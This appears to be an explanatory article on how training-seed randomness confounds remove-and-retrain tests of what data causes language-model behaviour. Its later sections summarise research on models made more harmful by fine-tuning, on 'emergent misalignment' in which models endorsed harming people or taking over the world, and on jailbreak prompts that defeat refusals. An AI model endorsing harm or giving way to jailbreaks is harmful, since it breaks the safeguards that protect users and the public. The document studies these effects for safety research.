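# Random-seed variance and retraining tests of what causes a language model's behavior

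## What does removing data and retraining test, and where does chance come in?

Removing data and retraining tests whether that data causes a language model's behavior. Researchers delete the suspected data, train again, and measure the behavior in the new model. If the behavior has disappeared, they usually credit the deletion. But training includes random choices, so two models trained on identical data can behave differently, and the behavior may have disappeared by chance.

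### Training stages and seeds

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights that together turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers don't write down its behavior in advance. They train it in stages, adjusting the weights step by step on examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its broad base of information, from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This stage produces a base model. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and released the data for every stage of training, which few developers do.

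A base model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to follow them. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that guess whether a text was in a model's training data, describes this step as further next-token training on pairs of a prompt and a response. Preference training usually follows, using examples that each contain one prompt and two responses, one chosen and one rejected. It makes responses like the chosen one more likely relative to responses like the rejected one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on these pairs, without a separate model that scores responses. Some recipes add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers when they pass a check. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

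*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists the main places where chance enters the training of a neural network. The software draws the starting weights at random and shuffles the training examples before each pass through the data. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons during training so that the network does not fit its examples too closely. A random seed, a number the developer sets at the start, controls all these draws. Fine-tuning starts with weights from an existing base model, so only weights without a preset value need random ones, and the order of the data is often the main thing the seed still affects.

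A run is one complete execution of training, which produces one model. A recipe is the data, architecture and settings that define the training procedure, excluding the seed. Run-to-run variance is how much a behavior varies across runs of the same recipe. Deleting data changes the recipe, and retraining starts a new run.

### The test, step by step

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general procedure for pretraining data that also applies to later training stages with little change. The researcher first picks a behavior and a way to measure it, such as a set of questions that the model answers correctly. They then look for training examples that may have caused the behavior, using a text search or a data attribution method, which estimates how much each example contributed to a behavior. They delete these examples or replace them with unrelated material,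 keep the rest of the training recipe the same, and train again, either from scratch or from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on those examples. Finally, they measure the new model in the same way as the old one.

In their own case study, Nadkarni and colleagues examined how models learn facts such as the capital of France. Earlier work had found that models tend to know a fact when its two terms often appear in the same document. The researchers took the stretch of training data just before the model first got a fact right, replaced the documents that contained both terms, and retrained over that stretch. Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either term, which meant replacing 17.3 to 43.7 percent of the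 documents instead of 0.5 to 4.7 percent. Retraining therefore showed that documents containing both terms were only part of the cause, which counting documents could not have shown.

Researchers treat removing data and retraining as stronger evidence of what caused a behavior than finding similar examples in the training data. A large training set probably contains something that resembles almost any behavior, so finding such examples doesn't show that they had an effect. The model might have picked up the behavior elsewhere, or from many weak sources that no search would flag. Removal and retraining tests whether the behavior changes when the data does. Nadkarni and colleagues accordingly define a causal effect as a measurable change in behavior after a controlled change to the data. Under this definition, the data need not be the only cause, and the behavior need not disappear entirely.

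The same logic applies in post-training. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, ranked the 378,341 preference pairs of an open model by their likely contribution to a harmful behavior, removed the top of the ranking, retrained, and measured the behavior again. They call the retraining step causal validation. They explain that such tests are rare outside a few open models because other developers do not release the data and the intermediate checkpoints. Cost is another obstacle, and it makes it natural to stop after retraining one model. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, including about nine days of post-training, at a cost of $2.75 million at market rates.

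### Two changes at once

Suppose an assistant ends many of its replies with "as the sailors say". An auditor searches its 200,000 fine-tuning examples, finds 2,000 nautical ones, deletes them, and fine-tunes the same base model again. The new model never uses the phrase. People usually infer from a result like this that the deleted examples caused the habit.

Y(D, s) denotes a model's behavior, where D is the training data and s is everything random in the run. Y can be a rate, such as the share of replies that contain a given phrase, or it can be 1 if the model shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, use a fuller version in which the final weights depend on the data, the settings and the random choices. The settings are fixed here, so the notation omits them. The seed controls only part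 of s. For example, *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) describes how some operations in cuDNN, a library of GPU routines, vary from one execution to the next. Setting a seed doesn't control this variation, but a user can switch it off, which slows the run.

Let D′ be the data without the 2,000 examples. The auditor has compared Y(D, s₁) with Y(D′, s₂). Both arguments differ. Adding and subtracting Y(D, s₂), the result of a run that nobody carried out, separates the two changes:

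Y(D, s₁) − Y(D′, s₂) = [Y(D, s₁) − Y(D, s₂)] + [Y(D, s₂) − Y(D′, s₂)]

The left-hand bracket is the change that a new run would have caused on the full data. The right-hand bracket is the effect of the deletion with the randomness held fixed. The auditor wants the effect of the deletion but observes only the sum, so the two are confounded. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) describe each run as a single draw from a distribution over possible models, and note that this makes it hard to tell whether a change comes from the data or from the draw.

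How much the confound matters depends on the size of the noise. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) split a retrained model's output into its expected value given the data, F, and a noise term, ε, that averages to zero over runs. The difference between a model trained on D and one trained on D′ is then F(D) − F(D′) + ε₁ − ε₂. If the two noise terms are independent and have equal variance, the difference has twice the variance of a single run, so comparing two single models is noisier than measuring either one. They also retrained models on many random subsets of their data and compared the variance due to training noise with the variance due to the choice of subset. The median ratio was 3.43 for a small image classifier but only 0.19 and 0.39 for two fine-tuned language models, so there is no general figure for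 the noise that an auditor could subtract.

The smaller a deletion is, the more easily the noise of retraining can hide its effect. Researchers in data attribution met this problem early because their ideal test was to remove one example and retrain. Bae and colleagues report that this noise often hides the effect of a single example. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) tested this on a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with ten seeds and five checkpoints per seed. The mean p-value for the true effect of removing one image was 0.761, where a value below 0.05 would count as a detectable effect. Removing two thousand examples out of 200,000 should have a larger effect than removing one image, but the auditor does not know how much larger.

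The problem also turns up in routine data cleaning. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) studies whether language models can predict the results of training runs. The paper reports finding 22 records in the training pools that were related to the test runs, removing them, and retraining some of its models with the same recipe and three seeds. Skill on the main test sets changed by at most 0.022. The paper notes that the reruns "do not separate the removal from other training variation", and this caveat is warranted even for so small a change.

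### Four explanations for the missing habit

The auditor's result has at least four explanations.

1. The 2,000 examples caused the habit. Training tends to produce it when they are present and tends not to when they are absent.

2. The new run happened not to acquire the habit. Perhaps only some runs on the full data produce it, and the original model came from one of them. The way the inquiry began makes this more plausible than it sounds: the auditor investigated the phrase because this model used it. Had the first run turned out otherwise, nobody would have gone looking. A same-data rerun, that is, a new run on the full data, would begin to show how often the habit disappears by itself.

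3. Deleting any 2,000 examples would have done the same. Less data can mean fewer training steps and a different balance among what remains, and Nadkarni and colleagues warn that large removals alter word frequencies and shift the subject matter. A fragile habit might not survive any of this. The check is a random-removal control, a run from which the auditor deletes 2,000 examples picked at random. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, has such a control. It removed the sentences that seemed to support a grammatical pattern indirectly, and separately a matched random group of the same size. Accuracy fell further without the suspected sentences in all 75 comparisons. These came from 15 grammatical phenomena in each of five reference models, and the significance test rightly treats the five models as the units.

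4. The measurement was too coarse. The new model may still have the habit, only more rarely or on other kinds of prompt. If it uses the phrase in 5 percent of its replies and the auditor reads 20 of them, the chance of seeing none is 0.95²⁰, about 36 percent. With 100 replies it is about 0.6 percent.

Sampling more replies from the retrained model takes little compute and fixes the problem of coarse measurement, but it doesn't rule out a lucky run. Ten thousand replies would describe that model very precisely without showing what the next run of the same recipe would do. The explanations can also be true at once. The nautical examples might make the habit more common across runs, even if the auditor's particular run would have lacked it with those examples left in.

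### Occurrence rates

We can state the causal claim properly only in terms of many runs. Let p be the occurrence rate with the suspected data, meaning the share of runs on the full 200,000 examples that produce a model with the habit. Let q be the occurrence rate without that data, meaning the same share for runs on the remaining 198,000 examples. If 60 of 100 models trained on the full data ended their replies with "as the sailors say", and 5 of 100 trained on the reduced data did, we would estimate p = 0.6 and q = 0.05.

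Claiming that the examples promote the habit means claiming that p, the probability that a run on the full data produces the habit, is greater than q, the probability after the examples are deleted. If the deletion did nothing and the new run lacks the habit by chance, p and q are equal and p is below 1. If any deletion would have had the same effect, q is below p, but the probability after random removal is just as low as q. The auditor has only one model from each condition, the original with the habit and the retrained one without it. These results fit p = 0.6 and q = 0.05, but they also fit p = q = 0.6, where the deletion has no effect and a new run lacks the habit 40% of the time.

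When Y is 1 or 0, its average over runs is the occurrence rate, so p − q is the average effect of having the suspected data in the training set. Bae and colleagues define the corresponding quantity for a single example as a difference between two expected values over the randomness of training. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) equates this with the average treatment effect, which clinical trials estimate by comparing a treated group with an untreated one. One training run with the data and one without it are too few to estimate this effect reliably, just as one patient per group would be too few in a trial.

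Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, distinguish the question of what would happen on average if developers trained a new model without certain examples from the question of what those examples did to an existing model. An auditor may care about the second question. They point out that variation between runs on the same data is not attributable to the data. To make the question about a single model answerable, they fix every random choice, so that each dataset leads to exactly one result.

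The two questions are connected. Suppose we repeated each of the 100 full-data runs with the same s but without the 2,000 nautical examples, and assume that removing them never creates the habit. Of the 60 runs that had the habit, 5 would keep it and 55 would lose it. If a model trained on the full data has the habit, the probability that those examples caused it is then 55/60, or about 92 percent. Calculating this probability requires knowing p and q.

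For a yes-or-no behavior, the occurrence rate fully determines the spread across runs. A graded behavior, such as the percentage of replies with the phrase, can change in ways the average doesn't show. In a small demonstration by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, removing one training point shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions of different runs spread much further apart. To use p and q for a graded behavior, an auditor has to choose a threshold above which a model counts as having the habit, and should choose it before seeing the retrained model.

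## How much do fine-tuned models differ when only the seed changes?

To estimate how often a training recipe produces a behavior, researchers have to run the recipe many times, which is most practical at the fine-tuning stage. Every run may show the behavior, with only its strength varying by seed, or some runs may lack it. If the behavior disappears after a single retraining on reduced data, chance is a good explanation only if some runs on the full data also lack the behavior.

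### Early experiments with BERT

The first large experiments used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT doesn't write replies, so to use it for a task such as recognizing paraphrases, researchers add a small output layer with random starting weights and fine-tune the whole network on labeled examples. For *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) did this a total of 2,100 times across four tasks, using the version of BERT with 340 million weights. One seed set the output layer's starting weights and another set the order of the training examples. They varied only these two seeds, running every combination of 25 values of each for three small datasets (2,500 to 8,600 examples) and 15 values of each for a larger one (67,000 examples).

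Although the output layer makes up only 0.0006 percent of the model's weights, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.061, 0.069 and 0.101 on the three small datasets and 0.0028 on the larger one, where 1 is a perfect score. Earlier papers had reported about 70 percent accuracy for the same model and setup on one of the small tasks, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. The best of the 625 runs reached 77.3 percent, a gain that would normally be credited to a better method.

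Fixing one of the two seeds hardly reduced the spread. On the paraphrase task, the standard deviation averaged 0.058 across runs that shared an output layer and 0.059 across runs that shared a data order, compared with 0.061 across all runs. Most of the variation therefore came from the interaction between the two seeds, or from randomness that neither controlled. When a developer fine-tunes an assistant, the seed often changes only the data order, and varying that alone produced almost the full spread.

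Some seeds also did better than others across tasks. One set of starting weights had the best average on two of the four tasks, the second best on another and the third best on the last. A researcher who uses the same seed for every experiment may therefore get unusually good or bad results each time.

Much of the spread on the small datasets came from runs that learned nothing and scored about as well as always giving the most common answer, so the seed determined whether a model had the skill at all. Researchers had often blamed these failures on the small size of the datasets. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested that explanation in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* by cutting three datasets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuning with 25 seeds. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed than on the full datasets. When they trained for as many update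 steps as on the full dataset, no runs failed on two of the tasks and only one failed on the third. The runs had failed because training was too short, and the number of examples itself made little difference to stability.

With an unstable recipe, the shorter training that follows a deletion could therefore make more runs fail by itself, whichever examples the auditor deleted.

In the failed runs, the gradients, which determine how much each weight changes at each step, almost vanished in the lower layers. Only the top layers changed much, and the training loss stayed at the level of guessing between two answers. Mosbach and colleagues traced this partly to the standard BERT recipe, which leaves out a correction that Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights, normally uses to make the early steps smaller. By their formula, the correction cuts the first step to about 32 percent of its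 nominal size and the tenth to about 15 percent. When they restored it and trained for 20 passes over the data, the standard deviation across 25 seeds fell from 25.6 to 1.8 points on a grammar task, from 3.9 to 0.8 on the paraphrase task and from 4.5 to 2.7 on the sentence-inference task.

Even with better settings, successful runs with almost the same training loss differed in their accuracy on new examples. These differences can look larger than they are because a test contains a limited number of questions. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates real differences between runs from this effect, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs each of a smaller and a larger BERT on the paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimate for an unlimited supply of similar questions was only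 0.21. Its runs were about equally good overall but got different questions wrong. For the larger model, the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so some of its runs really were better than others. An auditor who measures a habit on a short, fixed list of prompts can likewise mistake a change on those prompts for a change in the habit.

### Same test score, different behavior

Failed runs are easy to spot because they do badly on the task. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found large differences between runs that all looked successful. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs for which the model has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples varied, as in the experiments by Dodge and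 colleagues.

On new pairs of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. On average, two models gave the same answer on 93.1 percent of the pairs. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts instead of grammar. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks whether both sentences use the same words will say it does. Guessing on HANS would give 50 percent accuracy. On these swapped sentences, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, with a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 17 points. On sentences with an added phrase, such as "the judge behind the manager saw the doctors", it ranged from 4 to 76 percent.

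Some results were similar across seeds. No model got more than 4 percent right on passive sentences where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. For example, the shortcut leads a model to infer from "the senators were helped by the managers" that the senators helped the managers. On most types of sentence where the shortcut gives the right answer, nearly all the models were close to perfect. All 100 models tended to follow the shortcut, but how strongly they did so depended on the type of sentence and, for some types, on the seed.

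Equal test scores therefore do not imply equal behavior on inputs unlike the training data. MNLI contains few examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a model can reach the same score with or without it. The same can happen with a habit like saying "as the sailors say" if the auditor's usual quality tests don't measure it. Two assistants can be equally helpful and accurate even though only one has the habit.

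Suppose a researcher had trained only the model that scored 66 percent on swapped sentences, and suspected that certain training examples had taught it the grammar. They delete those examples and retrain. Even if the deletion had no effect, the new model would score 19 percent on average, a drop of 47 points. Its MNLI score would barely change, so the deletion would seem to have removed only this one skill. If a deletion instead produced a model that handled passives well, the seed would be an unlikely explanation, because none of the 100 runs came close.

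Whether a model counts as using grammar depends on the cutoff the researcher chooses, but later work did find a division. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes two groups among McCoy's models, one that used syntactic features on the hardest word-overlap sentences and one that treated each sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words. When models divide like this, the share that show the behavior is a natural summary. That share can be very small. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment with 5,000 small recurrent networks, an older kind of language network, only a small number of which learned to combine known rules in new ways. A researcher who trained only a few would probably have concluded that the architecture could not learn to do this.

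### Harmful answers in newer models

Unlike BERT, which gives labels, current assistants write free text, and developers fine-tune them on instructions and answers. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much the seed affects the safety of such models. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca. Each dataset had 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They trained each of the four combinations with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. They then gave every model 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The harmfulness score was the share of requests the model fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

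In all four combinations, harmfulness rose substantially above that of the original model, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes on Dolly, one seed gave a score of 0.73 and another gave 0.82, a difference of about 40 requests out of 440.

The seed probably did not cause all of the gap between 0.73 and 0.82. The models wrote at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of each next word partly random. Even if five models had identical underlying rates, their highest and lowest scores on a single pass through 440 requests would differ by up to about 0.05 on average. Scores still varied at a temperature of zero, where Fraser and colleagues attribute any remaining variation to training. The 0.73 to 0.82 gap is also the largest among many comparisons, so typical gaps were smaller.

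One run would have been enough to show whether fine-tuning on these datasets makes these models less safe, but it might not be enough for smaller effects. Averaged over five seeds, Llama was more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at zero. The ranges overlapped so much, however, that a researcher with only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion, as Fraser and colleagues point out.

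Fraser and colleagues also used the five seeds to test what in the data caused the damage. They had Llama answer the same questions, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. These models were much less harmful than the ones trained on the original answers. With five runs per condition, one lucky seed is unlikely to explain the difference. The result did depend on the model, however. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini through the company's service, it became less harmful than it was before fine-tuning. They suspect that OpenAI applies its own safeguards during or after fine-tuning.

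### Cognitive biases

In the harmfulness results, the seed mainly changed the size of the effect. Its effect on cognitive biases was less regular. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three seeds for each combination. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

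They then measured 32 biases known from human psychology. Each test compares the model's answers to a neutral question with its answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after mentioning a figure of 74 percent. Scores run from −1 to 1. Zero means no bias, and a negative score means the model leaned the opposite way from people. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam. Results for two of the four recipes include the following:

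| Recipe | Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo on Tulu-2 | MMLU accuracy | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| OLMo on Tulu-2 | Framing effect | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| OLMo on Tulu-2 | Status-quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| T5 on Flan | MMLU accuracy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| T5 on Flan | Belief bias (valid arguments) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| T5 on Flan | In-group bias | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |

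All three OLMo runs showed the framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the answer, but it was only half as strong in one run as in the others. Status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, changed direction between runs. In-group bias, favoring members of one's own group, was close to zero in two T5 runs and strong in the third. None of these differences were apparent from the knowledge scores.

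The in-group bias scores also show how a removal test could mislead. Google's original Flan-T5, fine-tuned from T5 on Flan, scored 0.90. An auditor might suspect that some Flan examples caused the bias, delete them, retrain, and find the bias gone. Yet two of the three reruns by Itzhak and colleagues lacked the bias even though no one had deliberately removed suspected examples. The comparison is imperfect because the reruns changed the recipe as well as the seed, using LoRA and a sample of 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples. But the three reruns shared one recipe, and their scores still ranged from −0.08 to 0.67.

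Itzhak and colleagues conclude that training randomness adds only moderate variation and that pretraining is the main source of the biases. Their evidence supports this for the overall pattern across 32 biases. Belief bias on valid arguments, for example, was negative in all six OLMo runs and positive in all six T5 runs, whichever dataset they used. But a single bias can be far less stable than the average. In the OLMo runs on Tulu-2, the standard deviation across seeds averaged about 0.10 but ranged from 0.01 to 0.44. Three of the 32 biases in those runs scored at least 0.1 in one direction on one seed and at least 0.1 in the other direction on another, as did four in the T5 runs on Flan. Three seeds per recipe are enough to show this instability but give only rough figures for its size.

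### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, fine-tuned to write code with security holes, also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. Some of these answers endorsed harming people or taking over the world. The researchers used the term "emergent misalignment" for unintended, broad misbehavior that results from training on a narrow task. Because they claim that the training data causes this misbehavior, it matters how often a new run on the same data produces the same result.

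Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and a separate copy on secure code for comparison. They planned two seeds for every model. Each fine-tuned model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. They measured the effect as the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code, so a positive number means the model was less aligned after insecure code.

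Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed a statistically significant effect on both seeds. Three showed a significant effect on only one seed, six on neither, and one had no result for the second seed. The effect was 3.06 and 4.42 points in DeepSeek-V3.1, and 1.02 and 1.21 in Qwen3-235B.

The estimated effect was positive on both seeds in all three models with mixed results, so the data don't show that the seed switched emergent misalignment on and off. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect was 0.99 on one seed and 2.06 on the other, and the smaller one narrowly missed the conventional 0.05 significance threshold (p = 0.051). For the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, the effects were 1.34 and 2.29. Their p-values imply standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.9, so the difference between the seeds, 0.95, is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4. These models may have the effect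 on both seeds, with too few completions to detect it reliably when it is small.

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of the six models counted as unaffected, had an effect of 0.33 on the first seed and −0.37 on the second, and the second was statistically significant (p = 0.038). On that seed, the model trained on insecure code was slightly better aligned than the one trained on secure code. Either the direction of the effect depends on the seed, or one of the two results is due to chance, which is plausible among 23 tests.

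The significance tests don't show how often the effect occurs across runs, because they treat each completion as an observation and don't account for variation between runs. Even the models with consistent results have only two runs each. If half of all runs of a recipe produced the effect, both runs would show it a quarter of the time. The size of the effects in DeepSeek-V3.1 makes a chance result less plausible for that model, but two runs are too few to estimate precisely how often the effect occurs.

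The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and looked for the last copy with no significant effect. For Qwen3-235B, this was step 24 of 40 on one seed and step 12 on the other. If they had stopped training at step 24, they would have detected an effect on only one seed, even though the other seed showed it later in training.

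The content of the data made a bigger difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 became significantly more misaligned. They attribute this to the overlap between the advice and the test, which includes questions about harm and human safety. A behavior close to the training data may well appear more reliably than a distant side effect, but they report only one medical result per model, so they haven't tested whether the pattern holds across seeds. A consistent effect can also occur without this overlap. Fraser and colleagues found more harmful answers with every combination of open model and dataset, even though the datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, contained no safety-related questions. An auditor cannot yet predict from the behavior and the data alone whether the behavior will recur in the next run, and has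 to retrain on the full data to find out.

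## How much do pretrained models differ when only the seed changes?

The fine-tuning experiments above mostly compared runs that started from the same pretrained weights. An auditor who deletes pretraining data has to start again from new random weights, so the new model may differ from the old one in anything that depends on chance during pretraining. Because pretraining is expensive, most of the evidence on the size of these differences comes from a few collections of small models.

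### Twenty-five copies of BERT

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google (2021) pretrained the smaller version of BERT 25 times, creating the first large collection of models that differ only in seed. Every run used the same books and Wikipedia articles, code, settings and number of training steps (two million). Only the random starting weights and the order of the examples differed. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's own chips.

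Sellam and colleagues compared the models on standard language tasks by fine-tuning each one five times per task and averaging the scores, which removes much of the noise from fine-tuning. The original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models on most tasks. It beat all of them at recognizing duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at reading comprehension, but its training setup was slightly different, so the seed may not explain these two results.

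The models also gave mostly the same answers. On all but one of the tasks, two models agreed on more than 90 percent of ordinary test examples. Agreement was only 1 to 2 percent lower on average for models from different pretraining runs than for models fine-tuned from the same one. The pretraining seed mattered more on challenge sets such as HANS, which contain examples unlike the training data.

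Gender bias varied far more. Sellam and colleagues used Winogender, a test with 720 sentences about 60 occupations, in which a model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. They trained five small classifiers on top of each pretrained model and measured the correlation between its choices and the actual share of women and men in each occupation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Accuracy was about the same for all seeds, at 62.6 percent plus or minus 1.2 points, but the correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7.

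The average over all 25 seeds was about 0.42, so if an auditor had only one model and it scored 0.7, retraining on the same data with a different seed would probably have shown much less bias. Sellam and colleagues attribute some of the spread to the classifiers but a large part of it to pretraining. They then tested whether altering the training text reduces the bias.

### Fifty Pythia runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learn to predict the next word, as the models behind current assistants do, whereas BERT learns to fill in missing words. It added 45 pretraining runs to Pythia, a family of open models. With five existing runs, this gave ten seeds for each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 50 runs used the same code, settings and collection of English text. The seed determined the starting weights and how the software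 shuffled the documents and packed them into training sequences.

The researchers tested the models on eight question-answering benchmarks. Models of every size did no better than guessing on four of them, so the evidence on stability comes mainly from the other four. These test school science, everyday physical reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage. Accuracy on them was similar across seeds, except for two 410-million-weight models, seeds 3 and 4, which scored more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. These were also the only runs with loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss.

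If an auditor happened to get such a run after deleting data, the model would probably do worse at many things at once, and the spike would appear in the training log. Ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how often this happens. Two were bad, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 56 percent for the rate.

Van der Wal and colleagues used statistics of each model's weights to sort its checkpoints into five states. The stable runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers fell back into earlier states long before their scores dropped. Using this to stop bad runs early could not have saved much computing time, because the researchers could predict a run's final score reliably only after at least 120,000 of its 143,000 training steps.

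Models with similar accuracy again differed in their individual answers. On two science benchmarks, van der Wal and colleagues compared each model's answers with those of the original model of the same size. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If both models spread their answers evenly over four options, they would agree on 25 percent of the questions by chance, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean that they agreed on 62.5 percent. An auditor who asks why a model gets a particular question right is therefore studying a behavior that another run could easily lack, even if its overall score is the same.

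Measured gender bias also varied widely across the Pythia seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the variation comes from the tests. Some bias benchmarks are small or contain poor questions, so their scores may change when the underlying bias does not. They did not test this explanation. Sellam and colleagues used five classifiers per model, which helps separate variation due to pretraining from classifier noise. But they tested all their models on the same 60 occupations, and the ranking of the seeds might change with 60 others.

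### Refusals in 150 models

Neither collection contains assistants trained to refuse harmful requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) investigated whether refusals depend on the pretraining run. They started with billion-weight models from DataDecide, a public collection of pretrained models. The models came from 25 recipes that shared an architecture and settings and differed only in their pretraining data, with three seeds per recipe.

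Chang and colleagues then trained each of the 75 base models into an assistant twice, using a different post-training seed each time, for a total of 150 assistants. Post-training consisted of supervised fine-tuning, which included safety examples, followed by DPO. Every model received the same data, and the post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

The test consisted of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to stop the model from refusing. Each assistant answered every prompt 20 times, for a total of about 9.6 million replies, and another language model classified each reply as a refusal or a non-refusal. An assistant's non-refusal rate on a prompt is the share of its 20 replies that were not refusals, so an assistant that refused 15 times has a rate of 25 percent.

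To compare two models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation between their non-refusal rates across all the prompts. It is high when the prompts that one model often fails to refuse are also the ones that the other often fails to refuse. But 20 replies give only a rough estimate of each rate, so even two identical models would not reach a correlation of 1. The researchers corrected for this by estimating how reliable each model's rates were. They calculated the rates separately from the odd-numbered and even-numbered replies and correlated the two halves. If that correlation is h, the reliability of the full set of 20 replies is

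ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

The corrected correlation between models A and B is the observed correlation r divided by the geometric mean of their reliabilities:

r corrected = r / √(ρ_A × ρ_B)

Suppose the two halves correlate at 0.90 in both models. Each reliability is then 1.80/1.90, or about 0.947, and an observed correlation of 0.768 becomes 0.811.

The table shows the average corrected correlation for three kinds of pairs. The last column covers the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times out of ten, and shows the share that the other model also failed to refuse that often.

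| What the two models share | Correlation of non-refusal rates | Consistent failures that recur |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data and pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Two assistants built from the same base model failed on nearly the same prompts. When the base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation between the assistants' failure rates was 0.173 lower, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Squaring the correlations shows that one assistant's failure rates account for about 97 percent of the variation in the other's when they share a base model, 66 percent when they share only the data, and 61 percent when they share neither. The three kinds of pairs ranked in the same order on all 25 datasets.

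Any two of these models should agree to some extent, because some requests are easier to refuse than others. Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effects of the request and its surrounding text on a subset of 1,212 prompts. The difference between sharing a base model and sharing only the data then rose from 0.210 to 0.525. The high correlation between models from different runs therefore comes largely from how easy each prompt is to refuse in general.

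The prompts on which a model fails can identify its pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took one assistant from each of the 75 runs as a reference and matched the other 75 assistants to these references by their non-refusal rates. All 75 matches were correct. With just 50 randomly chosen prompts, they still found the right run 98 percent of the time. When they tried to identify the pretraining data of models from a run left out of the references, only 24 of 50 matches were correct, compared with about two expected from guessing.

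The last column of the table approximates a same-data rerun for a single failure, meaning a prompt that a model almost never refuses. In this experiment, 39.1 percent of such failures disappeared in a new run on unchanged data, and 41.3 percent disappeared with entirely different recipes. So if an auditor deletes the pretraining text that seems responsible for one failure, trains a new assistant from the beginning, and finds the failure gone, that is almost no evidence that the deleted text caused it.

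Part of the 39.1 percent comes from the strict cutoff. If a model fails to refuse a prompt 90 percent of the time, it has only about a 68 percent chance of failing 18 or more times in 20 new replies. Even among assistants that shared a base model, a quarter of the consistent failures did not recur. An auditor could reduce the cutoff's effect by collecting more replies and comparing failure rates directly, but the correlation between separate pretraining runs would still be lower.

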